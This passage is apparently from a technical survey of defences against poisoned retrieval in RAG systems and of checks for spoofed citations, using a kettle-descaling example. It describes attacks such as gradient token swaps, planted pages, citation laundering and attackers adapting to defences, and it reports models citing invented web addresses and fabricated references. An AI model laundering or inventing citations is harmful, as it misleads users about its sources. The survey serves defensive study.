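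Fluent attacks, which also include MIRAGE and SilentRetrieval, weaken any check for odd text. Such a check works only if planted text falls outside the range of genuine writing. That range is wide because real collections contain forum posts, parts lists and bad translations. Planted text can pass by falling anywhere within it, and each time the limit is tightened to catch more of that text, genuine pages are lost too.

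### Unusually long embeddings

Retrievers that use the raw dot product give higher scores to long embeddings, and optimisers exploit this. A norm filter removes documents whose embeddings exceed a set length. The check adds almost no computation because the system has already computed the embeddings.

Kim and colleagues set the limit at 1.7 for Contriever and 13 for DPR. The filter removed at least 95% of the planted documents from every attack on Contriever, including AdvDecoding's fluent ones, but almost none on DPR. A few DPR results were slightly below zero because the system replaced each removed document with the next in the ranking, which was sometimes also planted.

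The filter also removed many useful documents, lowering Contriever's ranking quality on HotpotQA from 0.604 to 0.383 when there was no attack. It doesn't help with retrievers that score by cosine similarity, because an attacker has no reason to produce a long embedding for them. The tests didn't include an attacker who deliberately keeps the embedding short.

### A few tokens that carry the match

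An optimised page's rank can depend on a few tokens. GMTP (gradient-based masked token probability) checks how natural those tokens are. For each token in a retrieved document, it calculates how strongly a small change in the token's embedding would affect the document's similarity to the question. HotFlip-style attacks use the same gradient to choose their token swaps.

GMTP then hides up to ten of the most influential tokens, one at a time, and has the language model BERT predict each from the surrounding text. It averages the probabilities of the five least predictable tokens and compares the result with a threshold:

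$$P(d)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}p_i,\qquad \text{remove } d \text{ if } P(d)<\lambda\bar{P}$$

$p_i$ is the probability that BERT gives to the original token, and $\bar{P}$ is the average score of 1,000 documents known to be relevant. $\lambda$ is 0.1, so GMTP removes documents that score less than a tenth of that average.

Suppose relevant documents average 0.25, so the threshold is 0.025. The five probabilities in the Tervolo manual might be 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30, which average 0.124, so GMTP keeps it. In a page with an adversarial string, all five might be around 0.0001, well below the threshold. The gap in the real data is about as wide. With DPR, planted documents averaged below 0.001 and genuine ones between 0.14 and 0.34.

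GMTP caught nearly all of AdvDecoding's documents, which the perplexity filter often missed. A few unlikely words barely change the perplexity of a long passage, so the passage can still seem fluent overall. GMTP can catch those words because it scores only the ones that most influence the passage's ranking.

The false-positive rate was 2–5%. That may understate the harm, because losing the right document matters more than losing an irrelevant one. On MS MARCO, GMTP lowered Contriever's ranking quality from 0.515 to 0.386 when there was no attack.

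More of PoisonedRAG's planted documents got past GMTP when Kim and colleagues gave the attack fewer optimised tokens, which left it more dependent on ordinary false statements. With five tokens, GMTP removed at least 96% of the planted documents that the search returned. With one token, the search returned fewer of them, but GMTP removed only 50–70%. By my calculation from their figures, 76 to 140 of the 1,000 planted documents got through with one token, compared with 6 to 21 with five. Kim and colleagues didn't test an attacker who designs text to defeat GMTP, but this test comes close.

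RAGMask tests more directly whether a document's score depends on a few tokens. It retrieves more documents than the system needs, hides one short stretch of each document at a time, and recalculates the document's similarity score against the query. If hiding a stretch lowers the score by more than a set amount, $\delta$, RAGMask deletes that stretch and ranks the documents again. A planted page that scores 0.93 with its string and 0.50 without it would drop out of the results.

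RAGMask's results depend heavily on $\delta$. On FiQA, a collection of about 58,000 financial documents, AdvRAGgen got a planted document into E5's results for 95% of questions. With $\delta$ = 0.01, RAGMask cut this to 7%, but the share of questions for which the search found a useful document also fell, from 74% to 66%. With $\delta$ = 0.1, that share did not fall, but the attack still succeeded for 49% of questions.

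RAGMask also needs a lot of computation. An 800-token chunk contains 80 stretches of ten tokens, so checking 20 chunks would take 1,600 extra runs of the retriever for every question. Engineers can do these runs in parallel, though, and retrievers are much smaller than the models that write the answers.

### Scores that change under small disturbances

If a page's rank depends on one string, its score should drop when that string is missing. RAGPart, from the same paper as RAGMask, uses this by cutting each document into five fragments and embedding them separately. It then averages the embeddings of every group of three fragments, which gives ten versions of the document. The system searches all ten sets of embeddings and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results.

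Suppose an attacker's string covers two of the five fragments. Nine of the ten groups contain at least one of them, so joining the fragments' text before embedding would leave the string in nearly every version. Averaging the fragments' embeddings instead dilutes the string's influence. If we assume a group is compromised only when it contains both fragments, the attacker controls three of the ten groups and loses the vote. However, the usual guarantee for voting schemes doesn't apply when the system keeps several documents instead of one.

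Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both defences against four attacks: two versions of HotFlip, a copied question, and AdvRAGgen. These are the results on Natural Questions, with ranges covering the four attacks:

| Retriever | Planted text retrieved: no defence | With RAGMask | With RAGPart | Useful document found: no defence | With RAGMask | With RAGPart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78–91% | 4–9% | 0–6% | 78% | 69% | 54% |
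| ANCE | 45–79% | 4–8% | 0–3% | 55% | 35% | 18% |
| E5 | 15–81% | 1–9% | 0–8% | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| GTE Large | 10–70% | 1–7% | 0–5% | 69% | 59% | 49% |

(RAGMask hid ten tokens at a time in the attack tests and one at a time in the tests of useful documents, so its columns don't describe exactly the same configuration.)

Both methods stop most of these attacks, but the paper understates the loss of useful documents by calling it minimal. With the ANCE retriever, RAGPart reduced the share of questions with a useful result from 55% to 18%, a loss few operators would accept to prevent an attack they may never face.

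When the researchers ran HotFlip for longer on E5, its success rate rose from 16% to 90% without a defence but stayed at 6% or less with RAGMask. They argue that beating RAGPart's averaging would require an embedding with an unusually large norm, which a check could catch, but they didn't test an attack designed to beat the averaging.

The planted documents in these tests were about unrelated subjects, so they needed extra text to rank at all. The powder company's page is already about the kettle, and Pathmanathan and colleagues say their defences may fail against such a page. They give the example of a document that places Mount Everest in Spain. It answers a question about Everest's location about as directly as a true document would, and a retriever can't determine which country is right.

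ProGRank disturbs the scoring process instead of cutting up the document. Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, score each passage 20 times, randomly hiding some of its tokens and switching off parts of the retriever. In each run $r$, they calculate a gradient $g_r$, which gives the direction in which a small set of the retriever's parameters would have to change to raise the score. They then measure how well the $R$ directions agree:

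$$\text{Rep}=\frac{\left\lVert\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}g_r\right\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lVert g_r\rVert^2}}$$

If two runs both give the gradient (1, 0), Rep is 1. If they give (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), and Rep is 0.71. ProGRank subtracts $-\ln(\text{Rep})$ from the passage's score, a penalty of 0 in the first case and about 0.35 in the second. Another penalty grows when the gradients from individual runs are far from the average. ProGRank applies both penalties mainly to high-scoring passages, since the others wouldn't be retrieved anyway.

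Without a defence, three attacks produced the false answer for 76–91% of questions, depending on the dataset, as judged by a language model. With ProGRank, the rate was zero. When the attacker designed the text to evade ProGRank, the rate was 2–3%, which was the best result among these methods against an adaptive attacker.

The test was small, though, with 300 questions and only 50 genuine passages to search for each. ProGRank took 4.7 seconds per question, compared with 14.6 for GMTP on the same set-up. On unattacked questions, ProGRank lowered answer quality from 0.440 to 0.304 on HotpotQA and from 0.235 to 0.202 on MS MARCO, but raised it from 0.175 to 0.225 on Natural Questions. ProGRank reorders passages without flagging any, so it has no false-positive rate, and the losses in answer quality are the nearest equivalent.

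### Keyword and embedding rankings that disagree

An optimised string aimed at a dense retriever may share few words with the question. Hybrid retrieval then acts as a check, because the page gets a poor keyword score. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, combined the two like this:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\alpha\,v(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\,b(q,d)$$

$v$ is the embedding score and $b$ is the BM25 score, both rescaled from 0 to 1 for each question. With a weight of $\alpha$ = 0.7 on $v$ and 0.3 on $b$, a planted page with $v$ = 1.0 and $b$ = 0.1 gets 0.73. A genuine page with $v$ = 0.8 and $b$ = 1.0 gets 0.86 and ranks higher.

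Thornton's attacks used pairs of planted documents and counted as retrieved only if both reached the top five. An attack also had to be stealthy, meaning that the documents appeared for fewer than 30% of harmless questions. These are the results on a collection of security questions and answers:

| Attack | Ranking | Both documents retrieved | Retrieved and stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for embeddings | Embeddings only | 38% | 6% |
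| Optimised for embeddings | Hybrid, $\alpha$ = 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Optimised for both scores | Hybrid, $\alpha$ = 0.7 | 100% | 20% |
| Optimised for both scores | Hybrid, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | 100% | 36% |
| Optimised for both scores | Hybrid, $\alpha$ = 0.3 | 100% | 44% |

Hybrid retrieval stopped all 50 attacks that weren't optimised for keywords. Adding keywords to the planted documents afterwards didn't help the attacks in any of 25 configurations. But when Thornton optimised for the keyword and vector scores together, every attack got both documents retrieved.

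Retrieval rose from 38% without the defence to 100% with it, and stealthy retrieval rose from 6% to between 20% and 44%. Thornton describes this as a partial failure, but compares the 38% for retrieval alone with the 20–44% for stealthy retrieval. Part of the increase may come from the collection, since the joint attacks had to outrank only 2,000 documents, while the others had to outrank 67,941.

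The paper's advice to use an $\alpha$ of 0.5 or lower is also hard to justify from these results. All three settings stopped the simpler attack, and 0.7 did best against the joint one.

On a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, even attacks that ignored keywords got both documents retrieved every time, with or without hybrid retrieval. Thornton counts these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for harmless questions, but that would suit a company that wants its page seen as widely as possible. In Sung and colleagues' experiments, an older form of hybrid retrieval also failed to keep out documents that copied the question.

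Hybrid retrieval is still worth having because it protects against attackers who neglect keywords. It adds little computation and many products already use it, although Thornton didn't measure how it affected the quality of ordinary results. But a rare-token anchor is itself a keyword, so a planted page that names the Tervolo and repeats the customer's question would do well on both the keyword and semantic similarity scores.

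### The same answer in several passages

Attackers often plant several passages that make the same false claim, so a defender can examine the retrieved passages as a group. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which measures how strongly each token in a passage pushes the language model towards starting an answer. TRACE ignores punctuation, common words and words from the question. If the same influential phrase recurs in enough passages, TRACE repeats the measurement with that phrase as the answer. It raises an alert if the same influential tokens recur again.

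The researchers tested TRACE on PoisonedRAG, with five planted passages per question and five passages retrieved, so nearly everything the model received could be planted. This is the easiest case for the method. With balanced settings, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised an alert for 13% of unattacked questions. In about 81% of attacks, it also identified at least part of the false answer, which would help an investigator find other copies of the claim.

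Genuine sources also agree with each other. The researchers found 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, and tested each question on three models. TRACE raised a false alarm in 39% of these tests.

TRACE took about one second to check a question on two of the models and nine seconds on a third. It needs access to the language model's gradients, so a company that rents a closed model couldn't use it there. The researchers didn't test it against attackers who adapt to it, and they excluded single planted documents from its scope.

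GuardRAG groups passages by their embeddings instead. The system in Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, retrieves ten passages instead of the usual five, drops near-duplicates and sorts the rest into clusters. It gives each cluster of three or more passages a suspicion score:

$$S=\cos(q,\mu)\cdot\ln(n+1)\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

$\mu$ is the centre of the cluster, $n$ is the number of passages in it, and $\sigma$ is their average distance from the centre. Five planted pages with a relevance of 0.85 and an average distance of 0.25 would score 6.1, while three genuine descaling guides with a relevance of 0.80 and an average distance of 0.45 would score 2.5. GuardRAG removes the highest-scoring cluster. It sets no minimum score, so it removes the genuine guides if they form the only cluster.

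Across three attacks and three datasets, GuardRAG removed 87–100% of the planted passages and at most 10% of the genuine ones. The false answer then appeared for 1–16% of questions, averaged over six language models. GuardRAG took 7.7 seconds per question.

Jiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the defence and selected passages that were less alike. The share of planted passages that GuardRAG removed fell to 72%, and the attack succeeded for 23% of questions, compared with 77% without GuardRAG. A simpler attack, which split five passages into two groups, succeeded for only 6% of questions.

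Without any attack, GuardRAG removed 11% of genuine passages. When the researchers added genuine passages that paraphrased each other, the removal rate rose to 36%, and the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 72%. In one example, the question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. GuardRAG removed all five planted passages and all four that gave the right county, leaving only a page of apartment listings. The model still answered correctly, but it had no evidence to cite.

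### Which checks flag names, codes and foreign text?

Manuals, parts lists and scientific papers often contain rare wording, which several of these checks can wrongly flag as an attack. The published false-positive rates don't report such text separately, so most of what follows is inference from how the methods work.

Perplexity filters are an obvious risk. GPT-2 learned mainly from English, so it would find a Hungarian page surprising however well someone had written it. A leaflet with descaling instructions in six languages and a list of part numbers would look even worse. (The sticky-token detector described earlier doesn't have this problem, but it tests a model's vocabulary, not its documents.)

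GMTP averages the probabilities of five tokens, so a page can contain a few rare words without being flagged. If BERT gives the three fragments of "Tervolo" a probability of 0.001 each and the other two tokens 0.10 and 0.15, the score is about 0.05, and the page passes a threshold of 0.025. A spare-parts page whose five tokens all come from product codes would fail. Kim and colleagues found that averaging too few tokens hurt retrieval because relevant documents can contain rare but important words.

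RAGMask could penalise a genuine page for the word that makes it relevant. If hiding "Tervolo" lowers the manual's score from 0.80 to 0.70, RAGMask with a $\delta$ of 0.01 deletes the name, and the manual is then ranked as a general page about kettles. ProGRank might have a milder version of this problem, since only some of its runs would hide the name.

The only direct evidence is Thornton's test of a detector that flags documents with many rare words. The detector scored an F1 of 0.400 on Wikipedia and 0.010 on the security collection, where ordinary documents use terms like "injection" and "bypass". A rare-word detector tuned on general text could therefore be nearly useless on a technical collection.

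Hybrid retrieval has the opposite bias. It helps genuine pages that contain an exact name or code, but it lowers the rank of useful pages in other languages, which may share no words with the question. TRACE and GuardRAG raise false alarms because of agreement rather than rarity itself, so they are more likely to remove good evidence on a well-covered question.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

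Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms if planted text is rare enough. The share of flagged passages that are really planted is:

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of all passages that are planted, $t$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-positive rate. If an attacker plants ten passages among the 8.8 million in MS MARCO and a filter catches all ten with a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 88,000 genuine passages, so only about one in 8,800 flagged passages is planted. To flag no more genuine passages than planted ones, the filter would need a false-positive rate of about one in 880,000, far lower than any rate these studies report.

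Checking only the search results helps, because planted text is much more common there than in the whole collection. Suppose each question returns ten passages, and an attack gets one planted passage retrieved for one question in 1,000. Over 1,000 questions, the filter checks 10,000 passages and catches the planted one, but it still wrongly flags about 100 genuine ones. With GMTP's false-positive rate of 2–5%, that number would be roughly 200 to 500. TRACE raises one alert per question instead of per passage, and at the same attack rate it would produce about 150 false alerts for each true one. Chen and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend TRACE only as a first screening step.

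These ratios matter most if a person must investigate each alert. A system that silently drops flagged passages could tolerate more mistakes, since losing one result in 100 rarely changes an answer when several good sources remain. Mistakes do more harm when the query is about a rare name, because few pages mention it. In the earlier example, only four pages mention the Tervolo, and only the manual and perhaps the review would help with descaling. A filter that wrongly removes the manual and misses the powder company's fluent page helps the attacker.

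Rejecting a passage only when two filters both flag it can sharply reduce false alarms, provided the filters tend to wrongly flag different passages. Two independent filters, each with a 1% false-positive rate, would both flag 0.01% of genuine passages, or about 880 in MS MARCO. A perplexity filter and GMTP are unlikely to be independent, because a list of part numbers could fail both.

A check on which questions retrieve a document might better complement a check on its wording. Thornton calculated what share of each document's retrievals came from sensitive questions, such as how to bypass a login, and flagged documents that were almost never retrieved for anything else. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, this produced fewer than ten false alarms on each collection. It found 67% of the planted documents on Wikipedia but only 17% on the security collection, where genuine specialist pages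 may also be retrieved only for sensitive questions.

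## Can a spoofed citation be detected in a finished answer?

Once an answer is finished, a reader, an editor or another program can compare each claim with its citation, even if a planted page got past every filter. The check covers four questions. Does the cited source exist? Does it support the claim? Was the answer based on it? Is it trustworthy, given who could have written or edited it?

### Does the source exist?

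Invented sources are easy to detect in a system where the model can cite only numbered chunks, because software can compare each label with the list of chunks in the prompt. Wallat and colleagues never saw Command-R+ cite a document outside the five it had received. Invented sources are a bigger problem when the model writes out a web address or an academic reference.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents urlhealth, a tool for checking cited web addresses. It requests the page and, if the server reports that the page doesn't exist, looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. If it finds one, the page has since disappeared; otherwise, the model probably made the address up.

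By a similar test, 3–13% of the addresses cited by ten models and research agents had probably never existed. Most of these systems are well over a year old, so current rates may differ. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but the test can also overcount, because it treats a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it as invented. When they let three models check their own links with urlhealth, the share of dead links fell from 5–16% to below 1%. Another 10–20% of links remained unclassified, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors.

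Academic references have more parts to check. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, first looked up each reference's DOI, the permanent identifier that most journals assign to a paper, and compared the title registered there with the cited one. This comparison is needed because a false reference can carry another paper's identifier, which the reference-checking benchmark *CiteAudit* (2026) lists as a separate type of error. İlter then checked any identifier from the preprint site arXiv, and finally searched two large catalogues, Crossref and OpenAlex. A title had to be at least 85% similar to count as a match.

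Among 9,012 checkable references in 50 survey papers, İlter found 13 fabrications (0.14%). Nine were "chimeric", mixing details of real publications with invented ones. One gave the correct arXiv identifier for the paper Self-Refine, but listed made-up authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Anyone who looked up the identifier would find a real paper on the right subject. An automated comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine, and finding the others required reading the entries. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 17 similar references in computing education papers, all with real titles and at least some invented authors.

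Citation checks can also produce false positives. An earlier version of İlter's study reported that 17% of citations led nowhere. When İlter traced 731 of those 939 citations to the papers' source files, 652 led to the cited work and none was fabricated. Much of the error came from software that garbled the references while reading them from PDFs.

Off-the-shelf tools raise many false alarms too. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five of them on 104 references that they had checked by hand:

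| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Genuine references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

HalRef flagged 73% of the problem references and 75% of the genuine ones, so it did no better here than flagging at random. This may be partly because it is designed for papers in one conference's format. The references came from only three documents, one of which contained 26 of the 33 problem references, so the ranking could easily change on other papers.

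Even a perfect existence check would miss citation laundering. If an assistant credits the Tervolo manual with the warning about vinegar, the citation would pass because the manual is real and the link works.

### Does the source support the claim?

The standard method is an entailment check, in which a model reads the cited text and the claim and judges whether the text implies the claim. A citation can be relevant and still fail this check. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms, with a citation to a calculus textbook. The textbook covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums, so it doesn't support the claim.

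Guo tested a strict entailment check on CiteShade, the citation-laundering attack. The check accepted only two of the 13 laundered answers produced by the false article. But without an attack, it rejected the citations in 29 of 49 answers (59%), which would make it unusable in a product. Many of the errors involved sentences like "this information is from S2", which make no claim that a source could support. Guo warns that skipping such sentences would leave a loophole.

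The 59% may be somewhat too high. Guo treats all 49 as legitimate, but the model that wrote them answered only 46% of the questions correctly, so some of the rejected citations may have been bad.

Guo also argues that support checks are insufficient in principle because they can't distinguish a laundered citation from an honest mistake. That is true, but the distinction matters much less to the kettle owner, who needs to know that the assistant's claim isn't in the manual, than to someone investigating an attack.

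Other checkers make the same trade-off between missing bad citations and rejecting good ones. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five checkers on 208 scientific claims, each paired with a passage that people had judged to support it or not. Leung and colleagues tested eight language models as judges on 624 citations from one long report, many of which the researchers had deliberately corrupted.

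| Checker | Supported claims wrongly rejected | Bad citations caught |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B (Goo and colleagues) | 10% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 70% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 75% | 97% |
| Eight language models (Leung and colleagues) | 18–47% | about 86–100% of altered claims |
| Strict check (Guo) | 59% | 85% of laundered answers |

Guo's result is therefore bad but not unusual. The eight newer judges look better, although they worked on different material. The most expensive cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but the differences in how well the judges assessed support were within the margin of error.

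Error rates measured on one kind of text don't carry over reliably to another. DeBERTa-NLI rejected 75% of the supported claims in the test above, but when Goo and colleagues ran it on answers from real research assistants, it flagged at most about 18% of all citations. It must have rejected a smaller share of the supported citations there, unless most of the citations were bad and it missed nearly all of them.

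The most lenient checker flagged as few as 3% of citations in the same set of answers. The checkers also disagreed about which citations were bad, and one accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged. A claim that "5% of our citations are unsupported" therefore means little unless readers know which checker was used.

#### Choosing how strict to be

Many checkers produce a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to decide how low a score should trigger a flag. Goo and colleagues set this threshold using citations that people have already labelled as unsupported:

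$$\tau=s_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled bad citations, $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest of their scores, and $\alpha$ is the share of bad citations the operator is willing to miss. With 99 bad citations and $\alpha$ = 0.1, $k$ is 90, so the system flags every citation that scores at or below the 90th-lowest score. If a new bad citation resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible positions among theirs, so the citation has at least a 90% chance of being flagged.

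The guarantee depends on that resemblance. Goo and colleagues first set the threshold using mismatched passages from the same paper as the claim, which were easy to reject and scored 0.20 on average. They then tested it on harder cases, in which the passage was on the right topic but didn't support the specific claim. These averaged 0.50, and the threshold meant to catch 90% caught 37%. A laundered citation would probably be a harder case, since the attacker wants a source that looks relevant. Setting the threshold with harder examples restores the guarantee, but people then have to review more flagged citations.

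#### Repairing a failed citation

The same system tries to repair a citation before flagging it. BM25 ranks the other retrieved passages by the words they share with the claim, and the checker tests the top one. If it supports the claim, the system changes the citation to that passage. BM25 put the right passage first for 69% of the test questions.

If the prompt contains a planted page, repairing a citation could help the attacker. The powder company's page fully supports the warning about vinegar, so the system might replace a wrong citation with an accurate citation of that page. A support check can catch the wrong citation but would pass the new one, though the reader would at least see where the claim came from. Guo raises a similar concern about citation repair in general, that it can hide an attacker's continued control of the answer.

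#### Comparing the citation with the alternatives

An entailment check compares a statement with only the cited text, so it can't show whether the system had a better source available. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film script that supports a statement about inertia. The script would pass even if the system had also retrieved a physics textbook.

Their method gives a language model the question, all the retrieved sources and the full answer, and the model rates each statement's citations from 1 to 5. On answers without any attack, these ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings, compared with 0.41 for a standard entailment check and 0.61 for the best earlier method. Because the model sees all the sources, it might also detect that the manual contradicts the powder company's page. But Xu, Qi and colleagues didn't test planted sources, and a correlation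 with human ratings doesn't measure how many spoofed citations the method would catch.

### Did the source drive the answer?

A source can support a claim without having influenced it, for example when a model answers from memory and then finds a document that agrees. Guo's defence against CiteShade looks for the source that most influenced the answer.

The system first generates an answer as usual. It then removes one source at a time and runs the model again to calculate each source's influence, $\Delta_i$, with the same formula as before. Next it compares the most influential source with the cited one, $b$:

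$$\text{gap}=\max_i\Delta_i-\Delta_b$$

Guo calls this the causal citation gap. Suppose the three sources for the kettle question have influence values of 0.05 for a general descaling guide, 0.01 for the manual and 1.36 for the powder company's page. The gap is 1.36 − 0.01 = 1.35 if the answer cites the manual, and zero if it cites the powder company's page.

The system flags an answer if the gap exceeds a threshold. Guo sets the threshold so that 95% of answers without an attack fall at or below it, which made it zero on the reference model. When the system flags an answer, it deletes the most influential source and asks the model to answer again. The second answer about vinegar would be based on the manual and the general guide.

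These are the results on MultiModalQA, with 100 questions per attack:

| Attack | Laundered answers flagged | False-positive rate | Laundering without the defence | Laundering with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false sentence | 33% | 11% | 6% | 4% |
| Explicit instruction | 77% | 6% | 13% | 3% |
| False article, no instruction | 46% | 15% | 13% | 7% |
| False article adapted to the defence | 43% | – | 21% | 12% |

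The test flagged 77% of laundered answers when the planted source contained an instruction and 46% when it was a false article. Accuracy on unattacked questions stayed at 46%, and the correct answer returned in roughly 40% of flagged cases.

Guo understates the false-positive rates by dividing the false alarms by all answers with citations, including the laundered ones. Dividing by only the answers that weren't laundered would raise the 6% rate to about 9% and the 15% rate to about 21%.

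A better threshold wouldn't help much with the false article. The test flagged six of its 13 laundered answers. In the other seven, the trusted source the model wrongly cited was also the most influential one, so the gap was zero. This test can't replace a support check, because a source can strongly affect an answer without supporting it. For instance, the manual might supply most of the wording about heating elements while the powder company's page supplies the false warning.

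#### Where the causal test breaks down

The method works badly on models that cite loosely even when nobody is attacking them. To leave 95% of unattacked answers unflagged, the threshold had to be 101.8 on Qwen3-4B and 14.7 on Phi-4-mini, and at those levels the test caught no laundering. Lowering the thresholds to zero produced false-positive rates of 28–45%. These two models were also more vulnerable to the false article than the reference model.

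An attacker who knows about the test also succeeds more often. Guo's adapted article raised laundering from 13% to 21% without the defence, and from 7% to 12% with it. The test flagged nearly the same share of laundered answers as before, so the gain came from more frequent laundering rather than better evasion. The defence still roughly halved the adapted attack's success rate.

Removing one source at a time gives misleading results when two sources say the same thing. Suppose two honest guides both say that vinegar is safe, and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.80. Removing either guide lowers the probability only to 0.78, because the other still supports the answer. Each guide's influence is only about 0.001, although together they may have determined the answer. An unrelated source with an influence of 0.01 would look more important than either. Guo acknowledges this weakness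 but tested only attackers with a single source.

Another limit is the number of model runs. Three sources require four runs, and 20 chunks would require 21. A faster version, which uses word overlap to choose two sources to test, flagged 46% of the laundered answers from the explicit instruction, compared with 77% for the full version.

TracLLM, a 2025 tool that Guo describes as the closest relative of this defence, searches more selectively for the texts that contributed most to an answer. It takes minutes per answer, so it suits investigating a known incident better than checking every response. It also does not check citations, so an investigator would have to compare its result with the cited source separately.

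Guo's test needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't reveal. Wallat and colleagues suggest a condition that an outsider can check from the text alone. If adding an irrelevant document leaves the answer unchanged, the citations shouldn't change either. A system whose citations do change probably chooses some of them for superficial reasons. But stable citations don't prove that the cited source drove the answer.

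### Who could have written the source?

If the assistant cites the powder company's own page for the company's claim, the citation passes the previous three checks, because the page exists, it supports the claim and the assistant based its answer on it. Detecting the problem then requires judging the source itself.

Part of that judgement is factual. Liu and colleagues rated publishing platforms by what they require to open an account, how long they take to review a post, how much they let people publish and how likely they are to delete posts. They call it a "citation–governance gap" when an AI search engine often cites a site where almost anyone can publish. A checker could show these ratings beside each citation, with the author's name and the date the page first appeared. For the kettle page, the most useful fact would be that its owner sells descaling powder.

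A checker that rejected everything from easily edited sites would also reject a careful repair technician's forum posts, which might be the only independent advice available for an obscure product.

A system can also use such judgements when producing the answer. CrAM, a 2025 method that Guo mentions, gives each source a credibility score and reduces the weight of low-scoring ones. In a much simplified version, if the model would otherwise give the manual and the powder company's page equal weight, credibility scores of 0.9 and 0.2 would change their shares to 82% and 18%.

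Guo says credibility scores can't help when the wrongly cited source is trusted, but this seems too strong. In a laundering attack, the false claim comes from the planted page, so giving that page less weight could keep the claim out of the answer, though Guo didn't test this.

Getting reliable scores is a harder problem. If they depend on the site, an attacker can publish on a site with a good score. A language model that judges the text might give a good score to confident, well-written prose, which is easy to produce. Human annotators can do better if they have alternatives to compare. In the CiteEval data, 6.7% of annotators' decisions about individual citations were to add a more credible source from those the system had retrieved. In a data void, the planted page may be the only source on the subject, which would leave annotators nothing to compare it with.

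None of these studies measures how often a provenance check would catch a planted page. The other three questions have published error rates, though poor ones. A provenance check depends mostly on whether someone recognises the publisher, notices a commercial or political interest, and looks for a second source that doesn't repeat the first.

### Which check catches which kind of spoofing?

The table applies the four questions to the three variants in MITRE's *Citations* entry, using the kettle examples. In each case, the assistant says that vinegar ruins the heating element. The results assume an accurate check, but real checks have the error rates given above.

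| Variant | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? | Did it drive the answer? | Is it trustworthy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong citation: the Tervolo manual | Yes | **No** | **Usually not**, but it can be the most influential source | Yes |
| Invented citation: "Tervolo Service Bulletin 14" | **No**, unless someone has since created it | No text to check | **No** | No publisher to judge |
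| Accurate citation of attacker's data: the powder company's page | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No**, if the checker recognises the publisher's interest |
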